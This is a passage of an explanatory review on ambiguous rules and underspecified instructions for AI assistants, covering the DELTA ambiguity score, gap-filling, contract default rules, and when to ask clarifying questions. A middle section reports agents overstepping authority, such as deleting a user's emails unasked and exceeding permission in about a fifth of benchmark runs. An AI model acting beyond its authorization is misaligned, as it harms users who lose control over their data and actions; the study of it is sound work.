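A developer would want to know whether judges are unsure how a rule applies or are each sure but disagree. The rule may need more detail in the first case, but in the second, more detail may only show the judges what they disagree about. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) presents a score called DELTA that takes both problems into account. It covers any doubt about how a rule applies, including vagueness.

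Each rater reads a rule and a case, then answers whether the rule permits the case and whether it prohibits it. The judgment *r* is 1 if the rater says the rule only permits the case, 0 if the rater says it only prohibits the case, and 0.5 if the rater gives the same answer to both questions. Raters can easily give the same answer to both when, for example, the rule says students cannot use AI for homework and the case is a student using AI to quiz herself, which the rule doesn't clearly permit or prohibit.

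If *x* is the average judgment of all the raters, the score for the case is:

> d = 4*x*(1 − *x*)

If we treat each judgment as the probability that the rater would allow the case, then 2*x*(1 − *x*) is the chance that two verdicts drawn at random from the pool conflict. That chance is at most a half, so doubling it gives a score from 0 to 1. A rule's DELTA score is the average of these scores over all the cases.

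The score has two parts:

> d = 4 × (average of *r*(1 − *r*)) + 4 × (variance of *r*)

The first part measures indecision within raters and is zero if everyone has a definite view. The second measures disagreement between raters and is zero if all their judgments are the same. The two parts add up to *d* because the average of *r*(1 − *r*) is *x* minus the average of *r*², and the variance is the average of *r*² minus *x*². The *r*² averages cancel, leaving *x* − *x*², or *x*(1 − *x*).

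Here is how it works for thirty raters:

| Judgments | *x* | Indecision | Disagreement | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 undecided | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 permit, 15 prohibit | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 24 permit, 6 undecided | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 27 permit, 3 prohibit | 0.9 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Thirty people who have no idea whether a rule allows three-day fasts produce the same DELTA score as fifteen who are sure it does and fifteen who are sure it doesn't. Anyone using DELTA to improve a rule should therefore look separately at the score's two parts, individual uncertainty and disagreement between people. Dong and colleagues mention earlier work by Chen and Zhang which found that extra context helps with the first and discussion with the second. Even the separate parts don't show why a rater is undecided. The case may be borderline, or the rule may not address it.

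To test the score, the researchers wrote 20 university policies on speech, from a ban on physical violence to a commitment to "truth", and took 20 cases from real campus controversies. Thirty people, split equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents, judged each policy. The researchers then had a language model play thirty raters with different backgrounds. The model's scores ranked the policies in a somewhat similar order to people's scores, with a rank correlation of 0.48. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much less well.

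People can disagree about how to apply a rule even when its wording sounds clear. Dong and colleagues wrote ten policies that sounded vague but that they expected simulated raters to apply the same way, and ten that sounded concrete but depended on a contested idea. DELTA scored the first ten as the least ambiguous, while models asked to rate the policies directly put them in nearly the reverse order. The researchers designed the policies to fool direct ratings, so the result doesn't show how often the wording of real rules is misleading in this way. It is still a good reason to try a rule on actual cases before trusting how it sounds.

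### Whether to leave the terms open

Some terms may be better left vague, because exact limits go wrong in cases their authors didn't foresee. For example, a 48-hour limit on fasts would let a model help someone with diabetes plan a 47-hour fast. A rule against helping with "harmful" fasts would cover that case even if nobody had thought of it.

There is only weak evidence for another argument for open terms, that they help people reach agreement because two sides may accept the word "harmful" when they could never agree on a definition. Dong and colleagues applied DELTA, with simulated raters, to statements from four online public discussions, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. More ambiguous statements did not win broader support across opposing groups. In data from a British experiment on political discussion, fewer people strongly agreed with the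 more ambiguous statements, which won over hardly any opponents. These are only correlations, and bargaining between politicians may work differently.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues make a different case for openness. They use *ambiguity collapse* for cases where a language model settles on one of several legitimate interpretations of a term, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally work out what it should mean. They include vague terms in this. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to check its library for books that a new law prohibited for depicting "sex acts". The Bible is a borderline case, but the librarian would not learn that from a plain yes or no.

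Gur-Arieh and colleagues also criticise He and colleagues for treating disagreement between models as noise to be removed. If models disagree about what benefits humanity in 85% of conversations, Gur-Arieh and colleagues take this as a sign that reasonable people disagree too. In their view, getting every model to give the same answer would make things worse, because it would make a contested moral choice look like a fact. Defining the terms doesn't remove the problem, because borderline cases remain.

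This is a good objection to treating low entropy as the goal, but a less convincing defence of the disagreement that models show. A model that reverses its verdict when asked the same question again, as Clifford and colleagues' models did about a fifth of the time, isn't representing a moral tradition. The person planning a fast gains nothing from several reasonable views if the one they get depends on which model judged the training examples. They would be better off with a published limit of 48 hours, even a slightly wrong one, because they could plan around it and argue against it.

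The two sides are closer than they look. He et al. accept that ambiguity can be useful, but think it is riskier where no institutions guard against misinterpretation. Gur-Arieh et al. mainly object that no identifiable person decides what an open term means or has to defend that decision. When a law leaves a term open, judges apply it, give reasons and can be overruled. If a developer leaves "harmful" open and provides no similar process, the model will still give it a more precise meaning.

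Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe one remedy, in which a model applies several paraphrases of the same policy to each case. If the verdicts differ, the case goes to the people responsible for the policy, who can decide it and perhaps rewrite the rule. This should catch many borderline cases, but it will miss those where the model gives the same overconfident answer under every paraphrase.

They also suggest, more tentatively, that models could reason from decided examples, as judges do from precedents. The developer might publish advice to fast for one day as an acceptable example and advice to fast for ten days as a harmful one, and the model would have to explain which of them advice to fast for three days resembles more. "Harmful" could still cover cases nobody has thought of, and a user who disagreed with a refusal would have a specific explanation to dispute.

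## Supplying what the speaker left out

An assistant may know which bank the user means and how quiet the restaurant should be, but it also needs a headcount to reserve a table. The phrase "team dinner" doesn't give one, so the assistant has to find the number elsewhere or choose one. Which it should do depends largely on why the user left the number out.

### Why speakers leave things out

Speakers leave things out mainly because they expect the listener to cooperate. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in a conversation normally assume each will contribute what their shared purpose requires. Two of Grice's maxims are to give as much information as the purpose requires and to give no more. Grice compared this to mending a car, where someone who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

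The same expectation lets listeners fill gaps. In one of Grice's examples, a driver beside a stranded car says "I am out of petrol", and a passer-by replies "There is a garage round the corner." The passer-by doesn't say that the garage is open or sells petrol, but the driver can assume both, because the reply would be pointless if either were false. Similarly, someone who asks for a restaurant for Friday's dinner doesn't need to add that it should be open on Friday.

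Nobody could state everything even if they wanted to. Wagner and colleagues calculate that it would take about 300,000 characters, roughly the length of a novel, to pick out one image from all possible 250-by-250-pixel images. Most of those images are random noise that nobody would ask for, so real requests need far fewer words. But a user who wants a particular picture will still leave most of it undescribed.

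Leaving things out works only if the listener knows what the speaker expects them to know. The colleague who sent out the calendar invitation knows how many people are coming to dinner, but the user may forget that an AI assistant that can't see the calendar doesn't.

Omissions often seem to cause trouble. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations with Claude on Anthropic's website from April and May 2026. About half (49.7%) contained friction, which the Stanford researchers define as anything that slows the user's progress. In 18.8% of the conversations with friction, the cause was something the user had left out. In another 42.0%, the user had left something out and Claude had then misread the request. Together these make up about 30% of all the conversations.

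That figure is rough because a language model did the labelling. The researchers checked each type of label by hand on only ten conversations, and they also used those conversations to improve the labelling instructions. Friction can also be useful, for example when it leads the user to a better request, so many of these conversations may have ended well.

### Incomplete thoughts and missing details

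Some omissions leave the listener without a complete thought. On most accounts, "She is ready" is neither true nor false until we know what she is ready for. The philosopher Kent Bach uses the term *completion* for supplying the missing part. His example is "Steel isn't strong enough", which leaves out what the steel must be strong enough for.

Bach distinguishes completion from *expansion*, where the words already express a complete thought but the speaker means a narrower one. A mother who tells a child with a cut finger "You're not going to die" means that the child won't die from the cut. Instructions can need expansion too. "Invite everyone" expresses a complete thought, but an assistant that invites all 4,000 employees of the company to the team dinner has missed the narrower meaning, which is everyone on the team.

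Philosophers and linguists disagree about how often speakers express more than their words do. According to Wagner and colleagues, the linguist Robyn Carston argues that what a speaker expresses is always much richer than the words. Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore hold that even "She is ready" expresses a complete thought as it stands. Both sides accept that the speaker usually means something more specific, and an assistant has to work out what that is.

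Other omissions matter only when somebody has to act. We can tell the two kinds apart by imagining a finished result and asking whether it complies with the instruction. We can't say whether a room for twenty complies with "Get us a bigger room" unless we know which room it has to be bigger than. But a reservation for 8 pm clearly complies with "Book a restaurant for the team dinner on Friday", even though the instruction doesn't mention a time.

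The kind of detail a user leaves out affects where the assistant should look for it. Someone who asks for a bigger room must be comparing it with another room, probably one they just mentioned, so there is an answer to find, but someone who doesn't mention a time may never have chosen one.

### Four kinds of silence

Wagner and colleagues describe four situations in which a speaker leaves out a detail. The dinner instruction could contain all of them:

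| Kind of silence | Example |
|---|---|
| Clear intention | The user knows that eight people are coming and expects the assistant to know it too |
| Latent preference | The user has no budget in mind but will object on seeing a menu at $90 a head |
| Delegation | The user trusts the assistant to pick a sensible hour |
| Indifference | The user will accept any tablecloth |

Latent preferences are the hardest to handle, because the context doesn't contain the answer and the user doesn't know it yet. People discover these preferences by looking at results. Wagner and colleagues point to records from the image generator Midjourney, in which users' requests grew longer and more complex as they tried again. Some of the added words probably stated things that the users had wanted all along but thought too obvious to mention, such as "no extra fingers" in a portrait.

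Delegation and indifference both leave the choice to the assistant, but a user who delegates can still complain about a bad choice. A manager who tells an engineer to "handle the deployment" is relying on the engineer's judgment and will not accept just any outcome. Wagner and colleagues call the freedom that comes with delegation *weak autonomy* and the freedom that comes with indifference *strong autonomy*.

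The line between indifference and delegation is thin. Wagner and colleagues give "use any reasonable color scheme" as an example of indifference, but "reasonable" already excludes yellow text on a white background. Complete indifference is probably rare. One way to check for it is to imagine an extreme choice. A user who says that any hour is fine for dinner would still be annoyed by dinner at 4 pm, so they are delegating the choice of hour.

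### Stated and unstated constraints

Wagner and colleagues turn this into a simple model. A task has a set *M* of possible outputs, some constraints that the user states, and some that the user expects the assistant to meet without stating them. Each constraint is a test that an output either passes or fails:

> acceptable outputs = all *y* in *M* that pass every stated and every unstated constraint

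An output that violates an unstated constraint fails, just as it would if the constraint were stated. If the speaker doesn't care about a detail, such as the tablecloth, then no constraint of either kind applies to it, and outputs that differ only in that detail are all acceptable or all unacceptable.

Suppose the town has 20 restaurants, each with a free table at 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 pm on Friday. *M* contains 100 possible reservations. Six of the restaurants are quiet and near the bank, so 30 reservations meet the stated constraints. Only four of those six can seat the whole team within its budget, and the team would not want to start at 5 or 9. This leaves 4 × 3 = 12 acceptable reservations.

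An assistant that considered only the user's words and chose at random among the 30 reservations would succeed 40% of the time. If it found out the team size and the budget, it would choose among 20 and succeed 60% of the time. If it also avoided the two bad hours, it would always succeed, without needing to know anything else about what the user wanted.

The model's pass-or-fail test suits a budget better than it suits "quiet", which needs a more precise definition first. The model also treats the user's constraints as fixed from the start, while latent preferences appear during the task. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes a single attempt and that real users often need several.

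### Filling the gaps in the dinner instruction

An assistant can deal with omissions in five steps:

1. List what the task requires and the instruction doesn't settle.
2. Look for each answer in the context, such as earlier messages, the calendar and company policy.
3. For each remaining gap, decide which kind of silence it probably is.
4. Choose a default where the user has delegated the choice or doesn't care.
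5. Tell the user what it assumed.

For the first step, *LHAW* offers a checklist based on a study of why AI agents failed at office tasks. A request can lack its goal (what to produce), a constraint (such as a limit or deadline), an input (which file or system to use) or context (background knowledge, such as who "the team" are). The dinner instruction has a clear goal but lacks several constraints, including the number of guests, the time and the budget.

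With a calendar and a company expense policy to consult, the assistant can fill all three:

| Gap | What the context shows | Probable kind of silence | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guests | Eight people have accepted the invitation | Clear intention | 8 |
| Hour | The last three team dinners began at 7 pm | Delegation | 7 pm |
| Budget | The policy allows $50 a head | Clear intention or latent preference | At most $50 a head |

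Without that context, the three gaps need different treatment. 7 pm is still a sensible time for dinner. A moderately priced restaurant is a reasonable guess, but the user may find they have a preference once they see the menu, so the assistant should mention the price and pick a restaurant that allows free cancellation. There is no sensible default for the number of guests. The booking site may offer a table for two, but that reflects how most people use the site, not the size of this team. The assistant has to get the number from somebody or hold off booking.

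The report to the user can be short: "I booked a table for eight at 7 pm, based on the calendar replies. It should cost about $45 a head." The user can correct the number if two more people have accepted by phone. The assistant doesn't need to mention trivial assumptions, such as the tablecloth, because a long list of them would make the important ones harder to notice.

### How much a gap matters

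The kind of silence shows whose choice a detail is, but it doesn't show how much damage a wrong guess would do. *LHAW* sorts gaps by their effect on the outcome. The researchers took complete instructions for office work, programming and tasks with online tools, and had a language model identify pieces of information to remove. The model scored each piece for criticality (whether removing it would make the task fail) and guessability (whether an agent could infer it), using 0, 0.5 or 1:

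> priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

If the assistant can't see the calendar, the number of guests might score 1 for criticality and 0 for guessability, which gives it the highest possible priority, 1. The hour is just as critical but easier to guess, so its priority might be 0.5, while the tablecloth's is 0.

The researchers then had agents attempt each shortened task several times and classified the gap by what happened:

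| Class | Result of the attempts |
|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | All failed |
| Divergent | Some succeeded, but they ended in different ways |
| Benign | They succeeded and all ended in the same way |
| New task | All ended in the same way and completed a different but valid task |

The last class covers changes such as dropping the age range from a request to find every user aged 18 to 34. The shorter request is clear on its own, so an agent has no reason to suspect anything is missing.

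Of 233 shortened tasks from a simulated software company, 146 had outcome-critical gaps, 54 had divergent ones and only 15 had benign ones, while 18 had become new tasks. These proportions are weak evidence about everyday requests, because the researchers deliberately removed information that looked important. The classes also depend on the agent, since some critical gaps would be benign for an agent that guessed better. Two attempts that end differently may both be fine if the user doesn't care about the difference, so tests that accept only one result can wrongly fail an attempt.

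Replacing a detail with a vague phrase sometimes did more harm than deleting it. An agent told to use "the file" often confidently picked the wrong one, while an agent whose instructions mentioned no file was more likely to notice the gap. For the dinner, a phrase like "the usual budget" could similarly lead the assistant to treat the budget as settled without checking whether it knows the amount.

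### Default rules in contract law

Courts have long had to fill gaps in contracts, because the parties can't foresee everything either. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in most of the United States, a contract that omits the price can still be valid, and the buyer owes a reasonable price. If the parties set no delivery date, the seller must deliver within a reasonable time. But the Code has no such rule for quantity. If the written agreement doesn't show how many goods the buyer ordered, a court generally won't enforce it.

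*Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (Ayres and Gertner, 1989) distinguishes two kinds of default rule for terms that a contract leaves out. Many default rules try to supply what most people in the parties' position would have wanted. Others, called *penalty defaults*, set a term that at least one party would dislike, to give that party a reason to speak up. For example, when a contract omits the quantity, a court in effect sets it at zero, because the parties can state a quantity much more easily than the court can guess it.

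In the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), a mill stood idle because a carrier was late in delivering the mill's broken crankshaft to the engineers who were to make a new one. The court held that the carrier did not owe the mill's lost profits because it had no reason to foresee them. A miller who wants more protection therefore has to tell the carrier that a delay would keep the mill idle.

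The hour of the dinner is like a missing price, because an assistant can work out a reasonable time. The number of guests is like a missing quantity. A booking form that requires this number works like a penalty default, because somebody has to supply it. If the form fills in "2" automatically, nobody has to, and a wrong reservation becomes more likely.

The comparison with contract law is limited because a court fills a gap after a dispute has begun and has to be fair to both parties, while an assistant works for one person and can often find out what that person wants before doing anything. But contract law has the advantage that its default rules are public and change slowly, so a lawyer can leave out a delivery date knowing what a court will do. Users of a language model usually don't know its defaults.

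### What language models fill in by default

Those defaults matter most to developers, who may write one set of instructions for a product and use it in thousands of conversations. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, assembled 60 plausible requirements for three such products: a travel adviser, a tool that explains code and one that writes product descriptions. One requirement for the travel adviser was to warn users about the weather. The researchers wrote instructions that stated some requirements and left out others, then checked how often the models' replies met each one.

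In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. A requirement met in 90% of replies would fall below this cut-off, so the models did not necessarily ignore the requirement in the other cases. They reached the cut-off in 70.7% of cases for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but in 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as the weather warning.

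When a developer switches to a newer version of a model, the new version may fail unstated requirements that the old one met. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Meta's Llama 3. After an update, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write text that was easy to skim.

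Models met requirements less reliably when the instructions stated all of them. When the instructions contained a single requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19 requirements, GPT-4o met each one 85.0% of the time on average, and Llama 3.3 did so 79.7% of the time. A few requirements conflicted, but models also failed to meet many that were compatible with the rest.

Yang and colleagues got better results by having a program search for the best set of requirements to state. For Llama 3.3, this raised average accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the instructions by more than 40%, mostly because the program dropped requirements that the model already met. A developer who does this should keep the full list and test every requirement after each update, including those the instructions no longer mention.

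These models all date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may handle long lists better. The requirements were also somewhat artificial. A language model extracted or proposed them, and the researchers kept any that at least one of three people considered important. The finding about updates seems the most likely to hold for newer models, because a new version can change any behavior that the instructions don't specify.

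### When the missing details arrive later

Users often supply missing details in a later message, and an assistant that has already guessed then needs to give up its guess. Language models have been bad at this. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. One task asked how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. The answer is five hours, but a model that replies before the user mentions the melting may say three.

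Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average when the information arrived over several messages instead of all at once. Performance dropped even with only two messages. When models received all the pieces in one message, they did 95% as well as with the original instructions, so splitting the instructions was not in itself the problem. Spreading the information over several messages made the models' best attempts only 16% worse, but more than doubled the gap between their best and worst attempts.

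Laban and Hayashi found that models tended to propose a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on their earlier answers. Repeating all the user's information in a final message raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59% to 77%. The model scored 93% when it had the complete instruction from the start.

Newer models have improved somewhat. Laban's team found an average drop of 33% in models from GPT-5 onward, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same method in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* and found losses ranging from 14 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22 for the small model Qwen3-14B. *Found in Conversation* (2026) argues that training can close most of the gap.

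Li and colleagues also tested how much a model's own earlier replies contribute to the problem. They replaced each of those replies with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. This raised the average score by less than three points. It helped a lot in tasks where the model had to call software functions but made the results worse in programming, where the earlier replies presumably contained useful work. Removing old guesses therefore helps with only part of the problem, and removing every earlier reply may also discard work the assistant needs.

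A better approach is to keep what the user said separate from what the assistant assumed. If the assistant assumed eight people and the user later writes that twelve are coming, it should replace the number and recheck every choice that depended on it. For example, the restaurant it picked may have no table for twelve.

### Silence about the means

An instruction also omits most of the steps needed to carry it out, and a step isn't always allowed just because the user didn't rule it out. Suppose the only suitable restaurant is full on Friday because another team at the company has reserved the last large table. The assistant has access to the company's account and could cancel that reservation. The user didn't forbid this, but probably only because they never thought of it.

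The constraint model doesn't capture this problem if *M* contains only finished reservations, because two ways of getting the same table then count as the same output. The assistant needs constraints on its actions as well as on the result. Users rarely state the constraints on actions because, as Grice explained, they expect a cooperative listener to know them already.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stay within what users have authorised. In its opening example, Emily asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several conversations and deleted some messages without her permission. She loses nothing important.

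The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, collected 44 real cases of this kind and turned them into 286 tasks. For each task they specified the instruction, what counted as completing it, and which actions went beyond what the instruction allowed. The test environment did not block those actions, because being able to delete a file is different from having permission to delete it. Agents could complete every task without overstepping.

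Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and agent software. Higher reasoning effort made almost no difference (19.1%, compared with 19.3% for low effort). Agents that completed the task exceeded their authority about as often as agents overall. A user who checks only whether the task was completed would miss most of these cases.

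Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. That goes too far, because they built the tasks from cases in which agents had already overstepped, and everyday requests may lead agents to overstep less often. But they counted only the actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This suggests that an agent unsure whether it may take a step should consider asking. It doesn't prove that consulting prevents overstepping, since the agents decided for themselves when to consult.

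An assistant has to be able to take some steps the user didn't mention, such as looking up a phone number, without asking permission. Agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, has a useful test for which steps are allowed. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), an agent's authority includes acts that are necessary or incidental to what the principal wants done, as the agent reasonably understands it. Giving the restaurant the user's name is incidental to booking a table. Paying a $400 non-refundable deposit is doubtful, even if the restaurant requires one, because the user may prefer to eat elsewhere. Cancelling another team's reservation is clearly outside the assistant's authority. So was deleting Emily's emails, since the agent could have suggested which ones to delete without deleting any.

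## Deciding whether to ask, assume or hold back

An assistant has to estimate how useful an answer would be before deciding whether to ask a question. If it never asked, it would sometimes do damage that a short question could have prevented, such as deleting the wrong records. But most users would soon find it easier to do the work themselves if it asked about every doubtful detail.

### What an answer is worth

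Decision theorists have had a rule for this since the 1960s, which is to ask a question only if the answer is likely to save more than the question costs. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language models. For each answer the user might give, the assistant works out the best action and its expected loss. It then averages these losses, weighting each by how likely that answer is, and compares the average with the loss it expects if it acts at once:

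> value of a question = lowest expected loss now − average lowest expected loss after the answer

Given the earlier instruction "Delete the old test and staging records", the assistant was 90% sure that the user wanted all the staging records deleted. Wrongly deleting the recent ones would cause a loss of 100, while wrongly keeping them would cause a loss of only 2. Without asking, the best choice was therefore to delete only the old records, with an expected loss of 1.8. A clear and truthful answer would reduce that loss to zero, so it is worth 1.8. The assistant should ask if the question itself adds a loss of 1, but not if it adds a loss of 3.

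The main drawbacks of asking a question are the demand on the user's attention and any delay. These may be negligible if the user is at the keyboard, but much greater if an agent working overnight has to stop until morning. The assistant can reduce the delay by doing work that doesn't depend on the answer while it waits, such as deleting the old records.

The value of an answer depends on the stakes as well as on how unsure the assistant is. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that the user wants all the staging records deleted, and a wrong deletion would be a loss of 100. Deleting them has an expected loss of 1, the lowest it can achieve without asking, so an answer is worth 1. If it has no idea whether the team would prefer white or blue tablecloths, and the wrong colour would be a loss of 0.1, an answer is worth only 0.05. An assistant that asked whenever it was less than 95% sure would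 ask about the tablecloths but delete the records without asking.

Answers can also be wrong. If one reply in ten in the original example is mistaken, perhaps because the user is skimming, the value of asking falls from 1.8 to about 0.6, and a question with a penalty of 1 is no longer worth asking. A question has no value if the user would give the same reply whatever they meant, as with "Shall I delete the old test and staging records?"

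This rule undervalues questions that would confirm a decision without changing it. *Receiver-Conditioned Clarification for Multi-Agent Food Assistance* (2026) points out that such a decision can still need evidence to support it. For example, an assistant may be almost certain that the finance department will approve a $400 deposit, but it should still get the approval before paying.

### Several unknowns at once

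The rule is harder to apply when several facts are missing, because the value of one can depend on the others. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, give an example in which an agent plans door-to-door rides with two vehicles. They measure how much the safest possible plan could still lose, as a share of the best plan's cost, if the agent doesn't know a particular fact:

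| Missing fact | Loss if the agent has only the records | Loss if it knows everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, not 11:40 | 35.3% | 0.7% |
| No ride may last more than 25 minutes | 0% | 14.1% |

An agent that considered each question separately at the start would ask about the vehicle but see no reason to ask about ride times. It should therefore re-evaluate the remaining questions after every answer. This can still fail if two facts matter only in combination, because neither question seems worth asking alone.

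A value-of-information rule for deciding whether to ask needs estimates of how likely each possibility is and how a user would answer each candidate question. Dong, Hu and colleagues had the language model itself make these estimates. They tested the rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old, on guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, recommending flights and shopping online. They compared it with methods that asked a fixed number of questions, left the decision to the model, or kept asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The rule matched or beat the best of these methods in 18 of 20 conditions, although the researchers had tuned the competing methods for each task and had not tuned the rule.

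The rule did badly when the penalty for asking was high. In the animal and diagnosis games, a correct animal earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis earned 10. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, Gemini scored 5.01 using the rule, compared with 3.65 for the best competitor. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing would have scored 0. With accurate estimates, the rule shouldn't do worse on average than never asking, because it allows a question only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty. Gemini's estimates of what it would learn were probably too high. The researchers did find its probabilities less reliable for illnesses than for animals.

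An assistant can sometimes recognise a pointless question without estimating probabilities, by making its best plan under each possible answer. If the plans are the same, it doesn't need to ask. For example, an assistant booking a restaurant doesn't need to ask whether two undecided colleagues are coming if the restaurant would seat eight or ten people at the same table.

### Wording the question

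Different kinds of uncertainty call for different questions, because the user has a different job to do in replying. They can report what they meant by an ambiguous word, but may have to decide on the spot how far a vague one extends. For the dinner, the assistant might ask:

| Problem | Less useful question | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| "Bank" is ambiguous | "Can you clarify the location?" | "Do you mean by the river, or near your bank on Mill Street?" |
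| "Quiet" is vague | "How many decibels is quiet?" | "The Thai place is about as loud as last month's restaurant. Is that quiet enough?" |
| The number of guests is missing | "Any other details?" | "How many people are coming? Eight have accepted, so I'll book for eight unless you tell me otherwise." |

When an instruction is ambiguous, the assistant should offer the readings that would lead it to do different things. This shows the user what the misunderstanding is, which may not be obvious to someone who had only one reading in mind. The user should also be free to reject all the options, since the assistant may have missed the right one.

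When an instruction contains a vague term, such as "quiet" in a request for a quiet restaurant, the system should propose a limit or an example. It shouldn't ask whether the user meant "under 60 decibels" or "under 70 decibels", because the user may not have a particular limit in mind. In that case, they need information that helps them decide, such as a comparison with a restaurant they remember or the fact that every quieter one is a taxi ride away.

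When the assistant asks about a missing detail, it should name the detail and offer a default if it has a good one. A default makes the question quicker to answer and lets the assistant proceed if the user doesn't reply, but a user in a hurry may accept a bad default without noticing. The assistant should also consider why the user left the detail out. A user who meant to let the assistant choose the hour doesn't need a question about it, and one who has never thought about price may find it easier to react to a menu than to name a budget.

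Specific questions are also harder to misunderstand. In the planning tasks that Tang and colleagues designed, the person with the missing facts was allowed to answer only questions about a specific object, so the agent could learn the deadline by asking "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?" but not by asking "Any other constraints?" A real dispatcher might well answer the general question, but would have to remember the deadline and realise that the agent didn't know it.

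### Alternatives to asking

The assistant can often avoid a question by choosing an action that is easy to reverse. With the recoverable folder from the earlier example, the loss from wrongly removing the recent records is 5 instead of 100:

| Action | Expected total cost |
|---|---|
| Delete only the old records | 1.8 |
| Delete all the staging records | 10 |
| Ask first, if the question costs 1 | 1 |
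| Ask first, if the question costs 3 | 3 |
| Delete the old records and move the recent ones to the folder | 0.5 |

Once the folder is available, an answer is worth only 0.5, so even the less burdensome question isn't worth asking. The assistant still has to tell the user where the records are, because leaving them in a folder nobody knows about is not much better than deleting them.

When an action can't be undone, a draft or plan may be enough, such as an unsent email or a list of the records the assistant intends to delete. Some products now produce these by default. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe how GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in ChatGPT in March 2026, can show a plan before it starts work so that the user can redirect it partway through. A draft works well when users won't know what they prefer until they see a result.

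A draft takes longer to check than a question takes to answer, though, and the user may reject it without explaining why. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the person with the missing facts in 79 sessions with a planning agent. When the agent submitted a wrong plan, in 43% of their replies they said or hinted that it was wrong without giving the fact that would have corrected it. A language model playing the same part left out the fact in only 7% of such replies. An assistant that relies on corrections may therefore look better in tests with simulated users than with real ones.

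Stating an assumption takes less of the user's time than asking a question. "I assumed 7 pm" is enough for a booking that the user can change for free. But a stated assumption cannot replace a question if the user will read it only after the harm is done, as with "I assumed you wanted this morning's records deleted too."

The assistant can also hold back from the doubtful part of the task. This is usually right when the action is irreversible, the user is away and waiting does little harm. But waiting can be more dangerous than acting. In the version of the example where the company must erase personal data by midnight, leaving the recent records in place had an expected loss of 45, compared with 10 for deleting everything. An answer would be worth 10, so the assistant should try to get one. If nobody has replied by 11:45 p.m., it should delete the records, assuming the figures are right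 and it has the authority to delete them.

### How often language models ask

Language models seldom ask for clarification on their own. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of factual questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear. When told to judge whether each question was ambiguous, nine of the ten models recognised between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. In a separate test, where the models had to answer the questions, all ten asked for clarification on fewer than 5% of the ambiguous ones.

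Su and Cardie conclude that models know a question is ambiguous but don't show it. The results for clear questions make that conclusion less convincing:

| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
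| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

Qwen2.5-14B labelled clear questions ambiguous almost as often as ambiguous ones, so it could hardly tell them apart. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could tell them apart to some extent, so they do show a gap between judging a question ambiguous and asking about it. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it did so slightly more often for clear questions (5.4%) than for ambiguous ones.

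The ten models tested are now old, and the researchers also discouraged them from asking by telling them to answer directly. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages reduced most of the already low rates further. Many of the questions also weren't ambiguous in the sense used here. "Who is Ben Stone?" is ambiguous because several characters have that name, but "Who was the president?" leaves out the year and the country.

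Later models behave similarly. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) took 250 complete requests from real users of a commercial assistant and wrote two less clear versions of each. The first obscured what the user wanted done, and the second also removed most of the details. A request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications" and then "Help me work on this article". The researchers call the benchmark VagueBench, but it mostly tests missing information rather than terms without sharp boundaries.

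None of the seven models they tested asked a question in response to more than 11% of either set. The highest rate was 10.8%, for GPT-5.4 on the requests with most details removed. Larger models weren't consistently better than smaller ones. The researchers also tried to make one model, Qwen3.5-27B, ask more often:

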